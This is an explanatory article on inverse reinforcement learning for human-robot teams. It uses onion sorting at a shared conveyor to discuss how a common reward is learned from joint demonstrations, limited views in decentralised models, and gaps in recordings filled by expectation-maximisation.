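# Inverse reinforcement learning for human-robot teams: learning a shared reward from team demonstrations

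## From one expert to a team

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of their behavior. It represents the person's goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, higher for what the person seeks and lower for what they avoid. Most IRL research concerns one expert working alone. The problem is harder when people work together, as when two people sort onions on opposite sides of a conveyor belt. Each picks up an onion, turns it over to look for blemishes, and drops it in a bin if it is bad or puts it back on the belt if it is good. A robot arm then takes the place of one of them.

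In *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) use this scene to ask whether a robot could learn its half of the job by watching two people do all of it. The robot needs to learn how to tell good onions from bad ones and what to do with each, which a single person could demonstrate. It also needs to learn how two workers share a belt, including when to reach and when to hold back because the other worker is already reaching. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues call an unwanted encounter, such as both workers reaching for the same onion, an adverse interaction. Nobody has written these habits of sharing down as rules or scores. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sengadu Suresh (2024) argues that programming a response to every possible situation is impractical.

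### How IRL works with one expert

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone making a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution for the starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

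In Sengadu Suresh's model of the onion task, one sorter's state consists of the onion's location (four possible values), the hand's location (four), the verdict on the onion (unknown, good or bad) and whether the partner is reaching in at the same moment (yes or no). That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 states. The sorter has six actions: choose an onion, pick it up, inspect it, place it on the conveyor, place it in the bin, or do nothing.

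A policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is worth about 60% of the same reward received now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a policy with the highest expected return. IRL starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. The learner has the states, the actions, usually the transition function, and some trajectories, which record the expert's states and actions but not the rewards. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and the set is large.

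Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and some early methods coped badly when no single reward function made the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put probabilities on whole trajectories instead. They describe each state by a list of features, and a vector of weights θ gives the reward per unit of each feature. If f(τ) is the total feature count along trajectory τ, the total reward is θ · f(τ), and the model is

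P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and two units about 7.4 times, so the model expects good behaviour mostly but leaves room for slips. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, and this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as the counts allow and adds no preference of its own.

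Learning then means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood L has a simple form:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

Here f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, and the sum is the expected count under the current weights. Suppose the sorters bin four blemished onions per batch on average, while the expected count is 2.5. The gradient for that feature is 1.5, so the algorithm raises the feature's weight, recomputes the expected counts and repeats until the two counts match. Recomputing takes the most computation, because each round requires working out how often someone acting on the current weights would visit every state.

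Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gain is modest, but it was measured on real behaviour at a large scale. However, the drivers worked alone rather than as a team, and the model pooled their trips as if one driver had made them all.

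The formula above is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied it by the transition probabilities and assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Sengadu Suresh points out that this version favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Its successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, measures the randomness of each choice given only what the agent could know at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

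### Why one expert's reward stays ambiguous

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behavior. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The maximum-entropy model partly resolves both ambiguities. Under a zero reward, all trajectories would be equally likely, which purposeful demonstrations contradict. Under a doubled reward, the expert would make fewer mistakes.

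It doesn't get rid of a subtler ambiguity. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and define a new reward

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change, known as potential-based shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other kind of added term has this guarantee unless one assumes more about the MDP. The reason for the invariance is a cancellation. Along a trajectory each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the discounting makes the two equal. What survives is −Φ of the starting state and a term for the final state that fades as the trajectory gets longer. No policy can change where it starts, so every policy's expected return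 shifts by the same amount.

At the conveyor, if we ignore discounting and let Φ be 5 when the sorter holds an onion and 0 otherwise, the shaped reward adds 5 points for picking up an onion and subtracts 5 for putting it down, wherever it goes. These changes cancel over any batch that starts and ends with empty hands, so the maximum-entropy model assigns every such batch the same probability under either reward. More demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish the two rewards, even though someone reading the shaped reward table would conclude that sorters like holding onions.

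How much it matters to recover the expert's true reward depends on what the reward is for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows.

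### Joint demonstrations and a common reward

With two sorters, i and j, the state becomes a pair s = (sᵢ, sⱼ) and so does the action, a = (aᵢ, aⱼ). A demonstration is a time-aligned record of both people, which Sengadu Suresh and colleagues write as

(⟨sᵢ⁰, sⱼ⁰⟩, ⟨aᵢ⁰, aⱼ⁰⟩, ⟨sᵢ¹, sⱼ¹⟩, ⟨aᵢ¹, aⱼ¹⟩, …)

with the superscript counting time steps. The alignment is essential. If one person's half of this joint demonstration lags by a second, a pause to let the partner through turns into a pause for no visible reason.

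The common reward is a single function R(s, a) of the joint state and joint action, which both teammates try to maximise. It can express things that a sum of separate rewards for each worker's own action can't. For example, the team might score 1 when exactly one worker reaches for an onion, 0 when neither does, and −5 when both reach and their hands collide. If holding back is worth 0 in the separate rewards, each worker's reach must be worth 1, so two reaches would total 2 instead of −5. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues split the common reward into a sum of individual terms where the workers cannot affect each other, and keep it as a single joint function where they can.

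The number of joint actions and states grows exponentially with team size. If each sorter has six actions, two sorters have 6 × 6 = 36 joint actions and three have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. The number of states grows faster, from 96 for one sorter to as many as 9,216 for two and 884,736 for three. A pair therefore has up to 331,776 combinations of joint state and joint action, compared with 576 for one person, and a few hours of recorded sorting will leave most of them unvisited. Neither sorter sees the whole joint state, a situation that decentralised models such as the Dec-MDP and the Dec-POMDP are designed to represent.

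### Why a teammate is not noise

There is a tempting shortcut around all this: keep the single-agent MDP for the robot and fold the human into the transition function. If the human follows a fixed policy πⱼ, the robot's world has the transition probabilities

Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) T(s, aᵢ, aⱼ, s′)

with the sum running over the human's actions aⱼ. From the robot's side the human is then one more source of chance, like a belt that sometimes jams. For a human who really does behave the same way whatever the robot does, the shortcut is correct.

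But people adjust to the robot. If the human reaches with probability p at a given moment, the scores above give the robot an expected score of (1 − p) − 5p, or 1 − 6p, for reaching and p for holding back. Reaching is better only if p is below one in seven. Suppose the human reached 10% of the time at such moments in the demonstrations. The robot's expected score is then 0.4 for reaching and 0.1 for holding back, so it always reaches. The human gets tired of waiting and starts to reach half the time. Reaching now has an expected score of −2 and holding back 0.5, but the robot's transition function is still based on the human reaching 10% of the time. Sengadu Suresh makes this objection to earlier work that modelled only the robot's states: when each worker takes the other's actions into account, neither follows a fixed policy while learning, and no fixed transition function describes them.

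The shortcut also distorts what IRL infers from the demonstrations. In the recordings that Sengadu Suresh describes, one sorter sometimes pauses to avoid a conflict over the shared space. An algorithm given only this sorter's state and actions has to account for the pause using those alone, perhaps by inferring a small reward for idling. A robot trained on that reward would idle at the wrong times.

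Group size matters here. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, compare two kinds of financial market. In an ordinary stock market, the actions of many traders partly cancel out, so a model of one trader can reasonably treat the rest as a random process. In a market dominated by a few large traders, each must consider what the others might do. Two people at a conveyor are close to the extreme of the second case.

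### From a central controller to adversarial training

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) avoided most of this difficulty in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first paper to pose IRL for several agents. They assumed a central controller that chooses every agent's actions to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' individual rewards. Their agents were four simulated traffic signals, each with 81 states and four actions. Together the signals had about 43 million joint states, far too many to solve at once. The researchers therefore weighted the signals equally, assumed that the state could be divided by intersection, and solved for one signal's reward at a time. This made the problem tractable by removing the interaction between agents from the learning step, a simplification that Lin and colleagues later criticised.

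In the traffic experiment, the learned policy agreed with the expert's in more and more states as the number of examples rose, until at around 8,000 examples the agreement began to fall because the learner had found a better policy. Traffic built up at the intersections under the expert's policy but stayed nearly constant under the learned one. This success has limited significance, since the "expert" was a short hand-written list of if-then rules and the simulator gave the learner the full state. But it does illustrate an advantage of having a reward rather than only a copy of the behaviour, because one can optimise the reward afresh.

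Researchers then turned to game theory, which models agents who respond to each other. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Lin and colleagues describe several methods based on game theory, including a 2012 approach by Reddy and colleagues that infers the agents' rewards one by one, assuming they play an equilibrium. Lin and colleagues also worked out five versions of the two-player problem, including one in which the players cooperate to maximise the sum of their values.

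In every version, the observer has to know in advance which kind of solution the players have adopted, because their actions alone don't reveal it. The stag hunt, a standard example that Lin and colleagues use, shows why. Two hunters get 2 each if both go for the stag and 1 each if both go for hares, while a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt hares, since neither gains by switching alone. An observer who sees them do this and assumes they are maximising their total reward will wrongly infer that hares are worth more than stags.

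The remaining obstacle was scale, because the sum Z(θ) runs over all trajectories and nobody can compute it for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Adversarial IRL replaces the sum with samples. It trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from learned behaviour, and the classifier supplies the reward. Fu and colleagues (2017) developed the method for one agent in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) extended it to several agents, each with its own reward, in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The 2023 onion-sorting work adapted it to a team with a common reward and partial views. Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL*, added human partners whose performance changes during the job, for instance because they tire.

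### What a learned reward is for

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for single-agent IRL, acquiring a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Yu and colleagues add a third, optimising the same reward again in a new environment. For a human-robot team, these uses become training the robot, explaining the team's behaviour, and transferring the reward to a new setting or partner. The reward must meet quite different requirements for each task.

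Explaining the team's behaviour means saying what the two sorters care about, for example how many missed blemishes they would accept to avoid one collision. Shaping can make this explanation wrong, as in the example of the sorters who seem to love holding onions. Training the robot for the same belt and the same kind of partner is much less demanding, because any reward that leads to good joint behaviour will do, even if it doesn't match what the people had in mind.

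A shaping term that depends on the states before and after an action stays harmless when the reward is transferred to a changed environment. But many algorithms learn a reward that depends only on the current state and the action, and such a reward can include the average potential of the next state under the old transition probabilities. With a faster belt or a different gripper, that average is wrong and the robot may pursue the wrong thing. Fu and colleagues aimed to learn "disentangled" rewards, which don't depend on the transition probabilities in this way. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues chose a reward that depends on states and actions, because learning disentangled rewards requires strong assumptions.

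For the robot, a new partner also changes the environment. A robot that has only copied one member of a pair will keep reaching as often as that person did, whoever its new partner is. If it has the shared reward, including the −5 for a collision, it can work out a new policy for a partner who reaches half the time and learn to hold back. It would still need a way to find out how often the new partner reaches.

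## What each teammate can see, and why it matters for the reward

How often a sorter reaches for an onion depends partly on what they can see. A worker who has just turned an onion over knows whether it is bad, but the partner across the belt may not. If the partner then reaches at the wrong moment, they may not mind collisions, or they may have been unable to see one coming. These explanations imply different rewards, so anyone applying IRL to a team has to establish who could see what before interpreting their actions.

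### Four models of a team

The multi-agent MDP (MMDP) is the most direct extension of the single-agent MDP. It has a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities that depend on everyone's actions, and one common reward. Every agent sees the full state. In a Markov game, every agent also sees the full state, but each has its own reward.

Sengadu Suresh and colleagues argue that neither model suits a shared conveyor, because the full state includes whether each worker has judged an onion to be bad. A robot can inspect the onion with its camera and judge it for itself, but the person holding the onion may judge it differently, and that person's judgment decides where the onion goes.

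Two other models allow for limited views. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, first presented in 2000) defined the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. The model adds a set of possible observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and an observation function O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that the agents observe o₁ and o₂ when actions a₁ and a₂ take the team from state s to s′. H is the number of time steps. With only one agent, the model reduces to the partially observable MDP (POMDP).

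The Dec-MDP has the same components and adds the condition that the agents' combined observations determine the state. Formally, there must be a function J such that J(o₁, o₂) = s′ whenever the agents can observe o₁ and o₂ on arriving in s′.

| Model | What each agent sees | Reward | Tuple for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDP | The full state | One common reward | ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, R⟩ |
| Markov game | The full state | One per agent | ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, R₁, R₂⟩ |
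| Dec-MDP | A part; all parts together give the state | One common reward | ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, H⟩, with the condition on J |
| Dec-POMDP | A part; some of the state may stay hidden from everyone | One common reward | ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, H⟩ |

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) illustrates the difference with two robots that try to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own coordinates but not the other's. Together, their coordinates make up the whole state, so this is a Dec-MDP. If the terrain also affects how the robots move and neither can sense it, the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP. At the conveyor, a Dec-MDP can represent a blemish that only one sorter has found, but rot hidden inside an onion would call for a Dec-POMDP.

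In both decentralised models, an agent's policy generally maps its whole history of observations to an action, because old observations can help it infer what the others are doing. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that the current local state is enough in one special case, a Dec-MDP in which no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. Two people who reach into the same space don't satisfy that condition. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues nevertheless use policies that depend only on the current local state, πᵢ: Sᵢ → Aᵢ. This keeps the problem manageable, but such policies can't represent, for example, a sorter who remembers that the partner picked up an onion three seconds ago and should be about to put it down. A modeller can fix this by adding the remembered fact to the local state, but that increases the number of states.

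### The likelihood of a joint demonstration

In maximum-entropy IRL, the assumption about who sees what enters through the formula for the probability of the demonstrations. If both teammates see the full state, the probability of a joint demonstration is

P = ρ(s⁰) ∏ₜ πᵢ(aᵢᵗ | sᵗ) πⱼ(aⱼᵗ | sᵗ) T(sᵗ, aᵗ, sᵗ⁺¹)

where ρ gives the probability of the starting state and the product runs over time steps. If each teammate has only a history of its own observations and actions, hᵢᵗ = (oᵢ⁰, aᵢ⁰, …, oᵢᵗ), the probability becomes

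P = ρ(s⁰, o⁰) ∏ₜ πᵢ(aᵢᵗ | hᵢᵗ) πⱼ(aⱼᵗ | hⱼᵗ) T(sᵗ, aᵗ, sᵗ⁺¹) O(oᵗ⁺¹ | sᵗ, aᵗ, sᵗ⁺¹)

Only the policies depend on the unknown reward, so ρ, T and O drop out when the learner takes logarithms and differentiates, leaving the gradient of a sum of terms such as log πⱼ(aⱼᵗ | hⱼᵗ). *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives a product of this kind with the current local state in place of the history.

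The full-state formula lets πⱼ assign one probability of reaching when the belt is free and another when an onion is about to land on it. The own-history formula requires the two probabilities to be equal if the partner has seen the same things in both situations.

The own-history formula requires each person's history. If each person's observation is part of the recorded state, the analyst can read the histories off the joint demonstration. Otherwise, the analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the observation sequences each person might have had. Gaps in the recording are a separate problem, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes a learner who sees the demonstration incompletely from an expert who sees the world incompletely.

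### A partner who can't see the onion

A small invented case shows what the wrong choice of formula does to the reward. A worker has inspected an onion and puts it back on the belt with probability 0.3 or drops it in the bin with probability 0.7. At the same moment the partner, who knows these odds but can't see which it will be, either reaches for the belt or waits. Reaching earns the team r = 1 if the belt is free and −c = −2 if their hands collide. Waiting earns 0. Suppose that the partner chooses by a softmax rule, the one-step version of the maximum-entropy model, so that the log-odds of reaching equal the difference in expected reward:

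log [P(reach) / P(wait)] = 0.7r − 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

The partner therefore reaches about 52.5% of the time, wherever the onion is going.

An analyst now studies the recording, which shows where every onion went, and assumes that the partner could see this too. The partner reached 52.5% of the time whether the onion went into the bin or back on the belt, so the analyst infers that reaching for a free belt and colliding are each worth +0.1. A robot trained on this reward would have a reason to reach into its partner's hand. A partner who could see where the onion went, and who had the true reward, would have reached 73% of the time for a free belt and 12% of the time when a collision was coming.

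With the right information model, the same recording gives a single equation, 0.7r − 0.3c = 0.1. The true values satisfy it, but so do r = 4 with c = 9, and r = 1/7 with c = 0, which puts no penalty on collisions. Even the reward that encourages collisions, r = 0.1 with c = −0.1, satisfies it. More recordings of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 but would not help identify which solution is correct.

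A change in conditions helps. Suppose that the next batch has more blemishes, so that 90% of the onions go into the bin, and that the partner knows it. The log-odds of reaching are now 0.9r − 0.1c = 0.7, and the partner reaches about 67% of the time. The equations for the two batches have exactly one solution, r = 1 and c = 2. With 1,000 recorded decisions in each batch, the standard error would be about 0.1 for r and 0.4 for c, so the collision penalty would still be rather uncertain. The second batch also gives the first analyst, who assumes that the partner sees everything, a reason to doubt that assumption, because the estimated value of reaching for a free belt rises from 0.1 to 0.7 although the job hasn't changed.

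The solution depends on the partner knowing the new odds. A partner who still expected 30% of the onions to come back would keep reaching 52.5% of the time. If the analyst assumed this partner knew the new odds, the two equations would give r = 0.1 and c = −0.1, and collisions would look desirable again. So the analyst needs to model what the partner believes as well as what the partner can see.

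### Looking and signalling can pass for preferences

Goldman and Zilberstein point out that when views are limited, an action can change the world, gather information or tell a teammate something. An IRL method that leaves out the last two purposes can explain actions taken to gather information or communicate only through the reward.

Sorters turn an onion over to find out whether it is bad. Suppose half the onions are bad, placing an onion correctly earns 1 and placing it incorrectly earns 0, and inspecting has an unknown reward x. A sorter expects 0.5 without inspecting and 1 + x with inspecting. Inspecting is better whenever x is above −0.5, so people who find it tedious may still inspect every onion. An analyst who assumes the sorters can already tell good onions from bad will think they could earn 1 without inspecting, and will conclude that x is above zero and that they enjoy inspecting.

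The right information model doesn't fully prevent this. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) gave their algorithms the expert's full POMDP except for the reward. In one of their test problems, a simulated agent has to reach "heaven" and avoid "hell" but doesn't know which side each is on, so it first makes a detour to a priest who can tell it. The true reward is +1 for heaven, −1 for hell and 0 everywhere else. From the expert's policy, their method recovered a reward that gives +1 for each step along the expert's route, including the detour. The optimal policy for the learned reward did as well as the expert's when scored by the true reward. But if a signpost at the start showed which side heaven was on, the learned reward would still encourage the agent to visit the priest.

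When Choi and Kim instead learned from trajectories, they allowed the reward only five features: one for each possible position of heaven and hell, and one for everywhere else. The reward therefore could not single out the detour. Two of their three methods still matched the expert's score of 8.64, and the third reached 8.49. The choice of features resolved an ambiguity that the behaviour did not, which is fine as long as the person choosing them already knows roughly what the expert wants.

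Signals to a teammate can mislead an observer in a similar way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a game in which a human and a robot share a reward but only the human knows what it is. In one example, the two cook either a sandwich from bread and meat or a soup from bread, meat and tomatoes. A human who wants soup could start with any of the three ingredients, but the robot can tell which dish to make only if the human starts with tomatoes. In larger problems, Malik and colleagues found solutions in which the human takes actions that are worse in themselves because they are clearer signals. An observer who assumes the robot already knows what the human wants would have to explain such actions as mistakes or as preferences, such as a taste for tomatoes.

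Varying the conditions can separate the explanations, as with the two batches of onions. If a scanner marked the bad onions, sorters who turn onions over to find the bad ones would stop doing so. If the robot already knew the recipe, a cook who started with tomatoes to signal it would no longer need to. People who actually prefer these actions would keep doing them in both cases.

### Why planning gets harder when views are limited

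The policies in the likelihood depend on the reward, and working out how means solving a planning problem. Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard that problem is in the worst case. They asked whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least a target K, given a model and a number of time steps smaller than the number of states.

An algorithm can answer this question for an ordinary MDP or an MMDP in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. For a POMDP, the question is PSPACE-complete, so the known exact algorithms take exponential time and a polynomial one probably doesn't exist. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the question is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, so a polynomial algorithm certainly doesn't exist, and any exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

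Their proof turns a tiling puzzle, in which square tiles must cover a large grid so that neighbouring tiles match, into a team task. Each of two agents sees a random position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The team loses a point if the two answers couldn't belong to one correct tiling. To be sure the team never loses a point, each agent needs an answer for every position, and all the answers have to fit together. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares has over a million positions, yet the agents receive their positions one bit at a time in 40 time steps. A short task with a small description can therefore require a very large plan.

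The 2000 paper also covered Dec-MDPs with three or more agents by adding a third agent who sees everything but cannot act or speak. The team's combined observations then reveal the whole state, but the problem is as hard as before. A longer 2002 paper, with Givan as a fourth author, extended the hardness result to two agents, and Goldman and Zilberstein cite it for the general result that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete. They also cite a 2003 paper by Rabinovich and colleagues showing that approximating the optimal solution is just as hard.

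Most of the difficulty comes from having to base actions on the history of observations. An agent with two observations can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories after ten time steps. With two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a last action to each history, a number with 309 digits. If the agent needed only the time step and one of two local states, it would have 2²⁰ policies, about a million. This is why Goldman and Zilberstein's special case, where the current local state is enough, is only NP-complete. If the agents can tell each other everything without penalty, the problem becomes an MMDP again.

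Planning is also easier when one teammate has full information. In the cooking game, a standard planner has to consider every way the human could assign an action to each possible recipe. With ten recipes and four actions for each teammate, that makes 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, combined choices per step. Because the human has full information, Malik and colleagues could compute the human's best response directly, which leaves only the robot's four actions to search.

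A typical IRL algorithm has to plan again every time it adjusts the reward, which multiplies the computation spent on planning. Choi and Kim measured this for single agents with limited views, and found that their algorithms spent an average of 78.83% of their running time solving intermediate POMDPs. In their largest test, a rover that samples rocks on a four-by-four grid, one method took more than eight hours with 1,024 features and ended with a policy worth −26.42, compared with 21.11 for the expert. A two-agent version would have to solve a harder planning problem each time it adjusted the reward.

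Using an approximate planner saves time but can distort the learned reward. If the planner fails to find a well-coordinated policy, its simulated team will collide more often than the people did, and the learner will raise the collision penalty to compensate for the planner's error.

These are worst-case results, and a particular sorting task may be much easier, but they raise doubt about whether the demonstrators act near-optimally. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect people to follow an optimal Dec-POMDP policy in lockstep, even when one can be computed. Softmax models allow for random slips, but people may also rely on habits, such as always letting the partner go first, and an algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour could treat such a habit as part of the reward.

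### How far IRL with limited views has come

Most of this research concerns a single agent. Choi and Kim's method reconstructs the expert's belief, a probability for each possible state, by applying Bayes' rule to the recorded actions and observations. The learner then looks for a reward that makes sense of the expert's actions given those beliefs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) said such methods were difficult to scale to practical problems because exact POMDP planning is hard.

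*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that handles tens of thousands of states, while most earlier methods handled tens. It replaces exact planning with a series of simpler linear problems, which guarantees only a locally optimal policy. Users can also state requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "visit these places in this order", so the demonstrations don't have to convey everything. In simulations that included a wheeled robot, these requirements helped most when demonstrations were scarce.

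Djeumou and colleagues also point out that if the expert saw more than the robot can, the robot's best policy may differ from the expert's even when the robot has exactly the right reward. This applies directly to a robot taking over a person's place. A robot with a poor camera should perhaps inspect onions for longer than the person it learned from, but a test that scores it on matching the person's actions would penalise it for doing so.

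Other work doesn't require specifying what the expert could see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents algorithms for problems in which someone gathers evidence and decides when to stop. They work without solving the POMDP or knowing how accurate the person's observations are. This approach fits the decision of when to stop turning an onion over, but not the problem of sharing a belt with somebody else.

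The closest work to IRL in a Dec-POMDP comes from research on swarms. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016) studied large groups of interchangeable agents, each of which sees only its surroundings. All agents share a policy and a reward function, which depends on the agent's own observation. They proved that, if the starting conditions treat all agents alike, the expected return for a given observation is the same for every agent. The learner can then treat the swarm as a single-agent problem and pool the experience of all its members.

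They tested this on two simulated systems from physics. In one, 200 particles move at constant speed, and each turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, with some random error. Each of the learner's agents observed only the difference between its own heading and that average. The learned reward was highest when an agent was aligned with its neighbours, and agents trained on it reproduced the collective motion, both while the group was settling and afterwards. These agents did better than agents trained on a hand-written reward for near-perfect alignment. The second system, a grid of 10,000 atoms that each adopt the majority state of their neighbours, gave similar results. There is no proof that the training algorithm converges, but it did in every simulation.

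Šošić and colleagues also proved a general version of the belt result. If agents can carry out a policy using their local views, every reward that makes it optimal for agents who see everything also makes it optimal for agents with local views, but the reverse does not hold in general. Limited views therefore tend to leave more candidate rewards. At the belt, the correct equation allowed a line of rewards, while the analyst who assumed full sight arrived at one.

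*Show me what you want* (2023) later applied IRL to the automatic design of robot swarms from demonstrations. But a person and a robot at a conveyor have different bodies and sensors and can't swap places, so they lack the symmetry that reduces a swarm to one agent. The policies that Šošić and colleagues used also react only to the current observation, with no memory of what a partner did a moment ago.

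Researchers studying mixed or small teams with limited views have mostly learned policies without inferring the reward. *R2BC* (2025) models robot teams as a Dec-POMDP with a common reward but learns only each robot's policy. Seo and colleagues take the common reward as given and learn how team members behave, building on an algorithm that assumes everyone can see the whole environment. The Dec-MDP that Sengadu Suresh and colleagues use for onion sorting does allow IRL for two unlike teammates with different views. It assumes that each teammate sees its own part of the state perfectly and that nothing relevant is hidden from both, so it would not cover an onion with rot inside that neither can see.

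## When the recording is incomplete or noisy

The partner who couldn't see the onion lacked information that the analyst had, but people can also act on information that the recording leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset has no blood pressure readings, ordinary IRL may assign treatment B the higher reward and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

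The doctors saw everything they needed, so modelling them with a POMDP would be wrong. It is the learner's view of the demonstration that is incomplete, and this needs a separate model. In a team recording, the demonstrators' and the learner's views can both be incomplete, as when a sorter can't see the blemish on the partner's onion and the camera loses sight of the sorter.

### From video to a joint demonstration

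For the two-person sorting task, Sengadu Suresh placed a depth camera behind each worker, pointing at the worker opposite. Software matched the frames from the two cameras by time. The neural network SA-Net (Soans, Asali and colleagues, 2019) then turned the colour and depth images into a state and an action for each worker, while an object detector, YOLOv5, classified each onion as blemished or unblemished. Joining the two workers' labels gave the joint demonstration. Four pairs of people each sorted ten batches of ten onions, which produced about 25,000 joint state-action pairs.

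Errors can enter at each stage. A change in lighting can make the detector misclassify an onion, and SA-Net can record a hand in the wrong place. The detector also can't see a blemish that faces the worker, so its classification may differ from the one the worker acts on. The variable that records whether both workers are reaching in at once is especially prone to error, because a mistake about either person's hand can make it wrong. When someone walks in front of a camera, SA-Net may produce no label.

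Some errors are systematic, so collecting more data doesn't average them out. At one stage, the robot's live camera feed reached the detector with its colour channels in the wrong order. Sengadu Suresh reports that fixing this greatly improved the detections. A similar error in the recordings would have made the detector mislabel the same kinds of onion every time.

### Filling in the hidden steps

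The simplest way to handle a gap is to drop the hidden steps and learn from the rest. This fails when something important happens mainly out of view. For instance, a robot that watches a patrol from a doorway may never see the patroller turn around, so it would have no data on where turning is rewarding.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) fills the gaps in instead. Bogert and colleagues brought it to IRL in 2016, and Bogert and Doshi describe it in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (2017). The algorithm starts with random reward weights and alternates two steps:

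- In the E-step, it considers every way of completing each gap and weights each completion by its probability, given the visible steps and the current reward. It then averages the feature counts over the completions.
- In the M-step, it runs maximum-entropy IRL on those averages as if they came from a complete recording, which gives new reward weights.

Suppose that a sorter handles ten bad onions. The camera records five going into the bin and one going back on the belt, and misses the other four. If the algorithm starts by assuming that the sorter bins bad onions half the time, it counts the hidden four as two in the bin and two on the belt. That makes seven out of ten in the bin, so the estimate rises to 0.7. The next round gives 0.78, and the estimate eventually settles at 5/6, the same as the share of the six visible onions that went into the bin. The hidden onions don't affect the final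 estimate, and they shouldn't, because the recording has no information about where they went.

Now suppose later frames show that the four onions are not on the belt. The E-step then assigns all four to the bin, and the estimate becomes 9/10. Under the softmax rule, the advantage of binning a bad onion over returning it rises from log 5 (about 1.6) to log 9 (about 2.2). So filling in missing steps helps when the visible steps on either side of a gap constrain what happened inside it.

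EM can converge to a local optimum, so Bogert and Doshi run it from several random starts and keep the solution with the greatest entropy.

### Summing over the hidden steps

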